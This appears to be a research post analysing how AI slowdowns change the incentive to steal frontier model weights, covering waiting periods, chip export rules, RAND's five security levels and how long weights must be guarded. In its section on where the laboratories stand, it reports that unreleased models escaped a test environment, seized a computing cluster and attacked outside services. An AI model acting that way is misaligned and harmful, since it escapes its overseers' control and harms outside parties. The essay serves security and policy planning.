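For these reasons the lasting effect is probably tiny. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was a pause at all, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for post-training anyway, which outsiders can't rule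 out.

### A wait that doesn't bind the thief

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a law that would slow AI's contribution to AI research. After finishing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

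An auditor could enforce a delay before internal deployment without seeing the model's weights. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the waiting period start on the day the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Until the period ends, the developer may use that version only for safety testing and further training. Further training is allowed because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

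A 60-day wait costs much less than 60 days of progress, because researchers can still use the previous model. If a wait lasts *W* days, it sets research back by

*W* × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast and the new one makes it twice as fast. A 60-day wait for the new model then delays research by six days. If the new model makes research five times as fast, the same wait delays it by 38 days. A waiting period therefore has more effect when each model is a big improvement on the last.

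The AI Futures Project modelled a 60- to 90-day wait on every small improvement, starting in January 2027. Lifland reports a median delay of about two months before AI can fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

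Suppose a deliberate slowdown means that AI takes 14 months to automate AI research instead of 12. On average, the frontier then moves at six sevenths of the pace it otherwise would have, so a stolen model that would have stayed near the frontier for six months stays near it for seven.

The wait could also help a thief in a way these figures leave out. Suppose a rival laboratory steals a model on the day its developer finishes it, and takes 30 days to get it running. If the developer must wait 90 days, the thief can use the model for research for 60 days before the developer may. Banerjee thought unreleased models that can speed up research were the most valuable to steal, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* already calls the incentives to steal companies' internal models strong. But if only safety testers may use the model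 during the wait, fewer copies are needed and fewer people need access, which should make it easier to guard. A developer that doesn't restrict access during the wait gives the thief a head start without getting this protection.

### Slowing only the followers

The main recent measure against followers is a US rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The US already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, says it wants to close that gap (BIS, 2026).

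Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or in certain other countries. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so most of the effect is still to come.

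The threshold would still allow a good deal of post-training. The 512 H800 chips that DeepSeek used to train R1 from V3-Base would fall below it, but pretraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would need far more chips. A Chinese company that lost its larger clusters abroad might therefore be able to improve an existing model but not pretrain a new one, so it would gain a lot from stolen weights.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still improved as much as before, Moonshot's pace would halve and a thief's lead over it would double, as in the earlier case where only the followers slow.

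That is probably the upper end of the effect. Moonshot may not lose all its access, and a release that takes a year may improve more than one that takes six months. The lead also depends on the fastest follower, so slowing Moonshot doesn't help a thief if someone else publishes an equally capable model.

The Business Times reports that American companies' safeguards against distillation delayed Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which was planned for November, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many weights. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models around three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.ai has fallen less far behind than the missed date suggests.

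Chinese companies also get restricted chips by other routes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have ended up in China.

The same American rule formally removed the separate export classification for model weights. That classification came from a January 2025 rule, which the government said in May 2025 it would not enforce. It covered lawful exports, so removing it makes little difference to a thief.

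### A freeze or a ceiling

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. They asked for the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, so the letter does not itself slow development. The AI Futures Project has gone further and drawn up plans for a slowdown.

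Its Plan A is a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly and in the open. Plan S is a stricter agreement to prevent superintelligence until somebody can develop it safely. Plan B applies if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. The US would continue as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

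How long a thief stays ahead of free models depends heavily on how an agreement treats developers who are behind. Suppose free models are 10.5 points below the stolen one and gain 14 points a year, as in the earlier example. If a treaty freezes every developer at its current level, the thief stays ahead for as long as the treaty holds. If it instead sets a single ceiling at the frontier's current level, free models can keep improving and match the stolen model after nine months. In both cases the stolen model stays near the frontier.

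Plan A is closer to the ceiling. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Publishing methods would help followers catch up and so shorten a thief's lead. But if the frontier gained only two points a year, a stolen model would take three and a half years to fall seven points behind.

A treaty would also give states a new reason to steal models. A government that has promised not to train a stronger model can still try to steal one, without the huge training run that inspectors would look for. The inspections could also leak sensitive information, a risk that the people who drafted the agreement behind Plan S acknowledge.

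OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a narrower common limit, based partly on perplexity, which shows how badly a pretrained model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would help, but less than other measures, partly because developers could game it.

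Such a limit would especially help a thief who can retrain the stolen model. In the earlier retraining example, the copy missed only the frontier's gains from pretraining. If those gains stopped, the copy would stay as close to the frontier as it was on the day of the theft until the limit ended, except for any gains the frontier made through secret methods.

### How much caution a lead can pay for

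Amodei wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. He considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. In his earlier essay from September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models available. He thinks they can learn far more from current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants the US to keep its export controls and seek coordination with China.

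The AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two is enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, while America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious, and then trying to negotiate a deal.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about the lead. Suppose the US is nine months ahead and slows to half pace while China continues at full pace. China catches up after 18 months. In that time the US has made nine months' worth of progress at its old pace, so it has gained nine months for caution. If the US stops completely, China catches up after nine months, and the US has again gained nine months. The gain is the same at any reduced pace, so gaining more time would require slowing China or reaching an agreement.

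As Gould and Bostock point out, the proposed measures don't come close to Amodei's year or two. But Amodei presents them as first steps, and he also supports measures that would lengthen the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument if alignment needs many years. If one more year would be enough, Amodei's plan could work with tighter chip controls. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, and it can't be worked out from the arithmetic.

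A theft would use up a developer's lead without allowing any caution, as in tlevin's example of two rivals. A developer that relies on its lead to slow down safely therefore has more to lose from a theft than one that plans to race regardless.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, is more sceptical of the case for slowing down. It finds empirical support for the employees' claim that companies are nearing the automation of AI research, but thinks there is mostly qualitative evidence about the risks and about whether pacing is the right response. It calls "pacing" vague and suggests a conditional version, in which the government identifies the most dangerous research activities and encourages companies to move staff and chips elsewhere if they cross a threshold.

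Under this version, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, and Amodei also expects progress to "still seem fast". A stolen model would then fall behind sooner than it does now. If pacing holds the frontier to 25 points a year instead of the 40 it would otherwise reach, a stolen model falls seven points behind in a little over three months, compared with six months at today's 14 points a year. An analyst should therefore use the actual pace of progress in the calculation, whatever the policy is called.

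David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The worry is reasonable because mandatory tests and embedded evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but the safety problem could still be real. If such rules also discouraged developers from publishing strong open-weight models, a stolen model would stay ahead of the free alternatives for longer.

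### Whether a slowdown rewards theft

The claim that slowing AI makes stealing it more attractive is an inference from the calculations. Few people, if any, have argued it directly, and the closest published arguments support only parts of it.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues that it becomes more important to stop Chinese companies from stealing model weights once those companies can no longer distil the models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy in which smuggled chips and stolen technology keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. In both accounts, theft replaces something the follower has lost. That reasoning makes sense when only the followers slow down, but it doesn't show that theft becomes more valuable when the leaders slow down.

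*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have worse models and algorithms to steal. A model stolen a year into a half-pace slowdown may lose its value more slowly, but it would start with less value because it would be seven points weaker than the one a thief could have taken without the slowdown.

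To see how strong the incentive could become, suppose everyone slows down and thieves have a 1 percent chance of taking a given model in any month. A theft on the first day gives them the model's whole lead over free alternatives, and a theft on the last day gives them nothing. If the lead lasts *L* months, their expected gain from that model is about

0.01 × *L*² / 2

months of advantage. For a nine-month lead this is 0.4 months, and for an 18-month lead it is 1.6, four times as much, because thieves have twice as long to try and get twice as much if they succeed early. But developers also build fewer models in a slowdown. If each model is replaced when its lead runs out, the expected gain per year rises from 0.54 months to 1.08, so it only doubles.

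A developer could cancel that increase by halving the monthly chance of theft, and a slowdown gives it more time to improve security. Six weeks may be enough to remove unnecessary access or limit how fast data can leave a building, but redesigning a data centre to resist a foreign intelligence service would take much longer. IFP's recommendation that the US government agree security guidelines for weights and test them in its own facility would also take time to carry out. If only the leaders slow down, the thief's lead over free models doesn't get longer, so any improvement in security is a net gain by that measure.

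The reply is strongest for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model would need to score 14 points above today's frontier to do that. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, the first such model will exist in one year, and if it rises seven points a year, the first will exist in two. The slowdown gives the developer an extra year to secure its systems before such a model exists, though it doesn't shorten the danger once someone has stolen one. Developers gain that year only if they postpone training, because a model trained on schedule exists just as early even if its release is postponed.

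Better security could also encourage racing, as tlevin's critic argued. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* adds that better security makes losing the race worse as well as winning it better, but describes the effect as only plausible.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Under such a rule, a company with poor security couldn't train a more valuable model until it had fixed the problem. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that blocking only dangerous deployments leaves a company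 free to keep discovering better algorithms, which someone could steal even if the company never builds a dangerous model. A thief with those algorithms and enough chips could then train the model that the rule had kept the company from training.

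## Deciding how long weights must be protected

A developer should guard a weights file until the last serious use for a stolen copy has ended, which may be long after the next model comes out. A use ends when the model is no longer good enough for it, or when the thief could download something just as good. If the model stays good enough for *E* months and a free replacement arrives after *R* months, theft stops mattering for that use after the shorter of the two. The developer works this out for every use it worries about and takes the longest answer:

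protection period = the largest value of min(*E*, *R*) across all uses

In the earlier example, a stolen model stays competitive for six months and free models match it after nine. A thief could use it to summarise intercepted emails for ten years, but could switch to a free model after nine months, so the developer should plan to protect the weights for nine months. Confidential data that the model memorised in training, such as the electricity company's network plans, have no free replacement, so only *E* determines how long they need protection.

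### The five security levels

How strong the protection should be depends on who would want the weights. RAND defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Storage only on servers, and a record of every copy |
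| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage with no outside connection, except for weights that are serving customers |

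SL3 is the first security level meant to stop insiders. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a company that lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so a leak is more likely than not. With five employees, the chance that all are honest is about 90 percent.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as having the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. That sum is realistic, since Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about as much (Brundage). RAND says only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most such operations. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others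 thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Where the laboratories stand

The leading laboratories don't appear to be close to SL5. IFP wrote in 2026 that AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced, state-backed thieves from taking their weights.

Anthropic's latest statement fits that judgement. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei explains the six-week training delay by saying the next models need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He doesn't say there which of RAND's security levels Anthropic had reached or was aiming for.

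IFP reports that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP doesn't report any theft of weights, but a network that a company's own models can take over is unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

The companies' published plans were also modest in 2025, when Nevo reviewed them in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Both companies may have better plans now. The undated forum post *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3.

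### How long SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being and expected some of the work to take years. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could already build SL5 data centres for running finished models, using proven technology. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and strict control over who enters the building. IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a small trial facility and $277–345 million for a large one.

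A secure data centre for finished models is a good start, but it doesn't protect weights that a spy has already copied from the training cluster. The training cluster is harder to secure because researchers keep changing their code and may spread one training run over several sites. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues confines each set of protected weights to a single facility and physically limits how much data can leave it. They acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

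Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to prepare in advance, because secure buildings and specially designed chips take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

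Companies may also need government help. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public investment in security that a company can't justify commercially. Several of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to AI companies and could profit from such spending. But RAND similarly concluded that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

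If SL5 takes two more years, it will come too late to protect today's models, by most of the measures so far. A stolen model stays ahead of free ones for about nine months at the current pace, or 18 months if everyone progresses at half that pace. A slowdown would still help, because the frontier would gain 14 points during those two years instead of 28.

A slowdown would also make the six-month switch more useful. Suppose a developer discovers only after training that a model needs SL5. If the developer has a nine-month lead, only three months remain by the time the new protection is working. Because the lead has also been shrinking, the protection can prevent only (3/9)², or a ninth, of the thief's total advantage. With an 18-month lead, it can prevent (12/18)², or four ninths. This benefit disappears if the followers don't slow down too.

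### Fixing flaws and stopping pathogens

A model's dangerous ability can remain useful to attackers after all these leads have ended. For the catastrophic misuse that worries Nevo most, *E* is the time until defences make the ability useless. A better model shortens that time only if defenders use it to protect themselves.

When a thief uses a stolen model to find a flaw in a program, the flaw stays useful until maintainers write a fix and users install it. RAND describes how the SamSam ransomware attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010–2012. A breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

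AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. About 4 percent had been fixed, though the final share should be higher, since maintainers will keep working through the reports. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws.

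If software flaws are found faster than maintainers can fix them, better AI can keep an old stolen model useful for longer. Suppose the stolen model can find 2,000 flaws in widely used programs, and maintainers fix 300 flaws a month. If only those 2,000 are reported, maintainers fix them all in about seven months. If a newer model finds 4,000 subtler flaws as well, and maintainers fix all 6,000 in random order, they need 20 months. In this case, slower AI progress would shorten the stolen model's useful life.

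A slowdown could instead keep a stolen model dangerous for longer if repairs depend on better AI. IFP suggests using AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of flaws. If current models aren't good enough for that, a slowdown would delay the work. The backlog in Anthropic's ledger suggests that repair is the bigger problem today, but the ledger covers only one company's programme.

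For hacking in general, *R* may be shorter than *E*. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which it estimated left the US around four months to prepare. Protecting the weights of such a model is worthwhile mainly if defenders use the extra months to repair their systems.

Defences against biological weapons improve more slowly, because nobody can send out a fix over the internet. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and production took most of the year. IFP argues that attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mainly lack manufacturing capacity and physical infrastructure, such as equipment that cleans the air in buildings. A developer should therefore expect *E* to be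 many years for a model that can really help somebody make a pathogen.

The evidence that current models can do this is mixed. IFP calls the question "hotly debated" and notes that, as of mid-2025, the measured help to novices was not significant, though models have improved on every biology benchmark since. A developer needs to apply such a long period only to models that have the ability or for which tests can't rule it out.

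### Retired models

Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop selling a model version after a median of 16 months. But developers may keep the weights for decades. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians. Neither promise includes a security standard, so outsiders can't tell how safe these archives are.

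Retired weights should be the easiest to protect. No customer needs them online, so a developer can keep them in the kind of isolated storage that RAND describes for SL5 and give very few people access.

The bigger risk is a forgotten copy. A model that served customers for more than a year may also have been on research machines, backup systems and a cloud provider's servers. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the developer guards the main one perfectly. Deleting the spare copies when a model retires takes little effort and doesn't break a promise to preserve the model.

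A slowdown would make the archived weights of retired models more sensitive. At today's pace, if free models trail closed ones by their usual nine months, they overtake a closed model about seven months before it retires at 16 months. If everyone slowed to half pace, that lag would double to 18 months, and a model retired at the same age would stay ahead of free ones for another two months. Developers would probably sell each model for longer, but if free models were late to learn a dangerous skill, an archived model could keep its lead in that skill for years after its developer stopped selling it.

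### Research secrets

A thief may prefer the methods behind a model to the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen method, such as a better way to train a model or select data, is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers. But the method can improve every model they build afterwards.

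Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the idea before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made each of their later models much easier to use.

A method loses its value when somebody finds a better one or when rivals discover it themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can take from weeks to years. If everyone made such discoveries half as often, a secret that would have lasted one year would last about two.

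A slowdown in methods alone prolongs the value of stolen weights less than that of a stolen secret method, because growing computing power keeps advancing the frontier. If methods account for half of the frontier's progress and improve at half their old pace, a stolen model stays near the frontier for eight months instead of six. The effect is as large for weights as for secret methods only if nearly all progress comes from methods. If only the leading company's research slows, it takes longer to replace its secrets, but rivals rediscover them as soon as before.

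A secret is also harder to protect than weights, which can stay on a few servers. A good idea may be short enough to leak in an overheard phone call, and researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and put them into code. The highest level of protection described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. It would also divide the most sensitive research into compartments and forbid anyone to work in more than one, which would seriously hinder a field where progress often comes from combining ideas.

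A secret that stays valuable for longer has more time to leak. If the chance of a leak is 5 percent a month, a method has a 54 percent chance of staying secret for one year and a 29 percent chance of staying secret for two. A slowdown in research therefore strengthens the case for protecting methods, but it won't double how long a company can expect to keep them to itself.

*Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, treats protecting secret methods as more urgent than protecting weights, and says companies should have been doing it "starting yesterday". It adds that weights will matter most as AI approaches human-level intelligence, but that securing them takes years of preparation. Putting methods first makes sense if the main threat is a state with its own large laboratory. Weights matter far more if the threat is a criminal or terrorist group, which couldn't train a frontier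 model even with the methods. A company can set separate security levels for the two, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company has just finished a model and expects that thieves could use it in four ways. The model can fall seven points behind before it stops being competitive, and free models are nine months behind it in general ability. The owners of a vulnerable type of industrial controller will finish replacing it in 15 months. Free models will need a year to learn to attack that controller. They will need two years to become as helpful with pathogens as the company's model, because their developers filter the training data. Each cell shows min(*E*, *R*) in months, where 120 means "ten years or more".

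| Use of the stolen model | Today's pace | Everyone at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with the leading companies | min(6, 9) = 6 | min(12, 18) = 12 |
| Private office work | min(120, 9) = 9 | min(120, 18) = 18 |
| Attacking the controllers | min(15, 12) = 12 | min(15, 24) = 15 |
| Making a pathogen | min(120, 24) = 24 | min(120, 48) = 48 |

The company should protect the file for two years at today's pace and for four years if everyone slows down. If only the frontier slows, the period stays at two years. Tests that ruled out the biological danger would cut the period to 12 months at today's pace and 18 months in the general slowdown, so good testing matters as much as the pace of progress.

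The level of protection the weights need changes over time. States are the most likely thieves for the first three uses, so the weights need SL5 for 12 months, or 18 months in the slowdown. After that, the main worry is terrorist groups, which SL3 should stop. But a state might still want help with pathogens, so the company should move the weights to isolated storage once it retires the model, because strong protection is cheap there.

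The company can't yet secure a whole training programme to SL5. It could restrict the finished model to a small secure data centre, as RAND proposes, or accept a known risk of theft. If it had foreseen the biological danger, it could also have postponed training until its security was better.

The company should redo the estimate when any of these things happens:

- **An open-weight model matches the file on private tests of a dangerous skill.** The reason for guarding the file against that use is then gone, even if the two models still differ on a general index.
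- **A major developer stops publishing its best weights.** Free replacements may then arrive much later than past lags suggest.
- **The frontier or the followers have changed pace for about a year.** A shorter change may be noise.
- **A new training method or tool makes old models more capable.** The company should test the archived model again with it, because a file that was harmless at retirement may no longer be.
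- **Defenders finish their repairs early or miss the date.** In the slowdown, a year's delay in replacing the controllers would extend that use from 15 months to 24.
- **Someone finds an unrecorded copy or signs of a break-in.** If a thief may already have the file, the company should start repairing whatever the model can attack, since guarding the original no longer helps against that thief.
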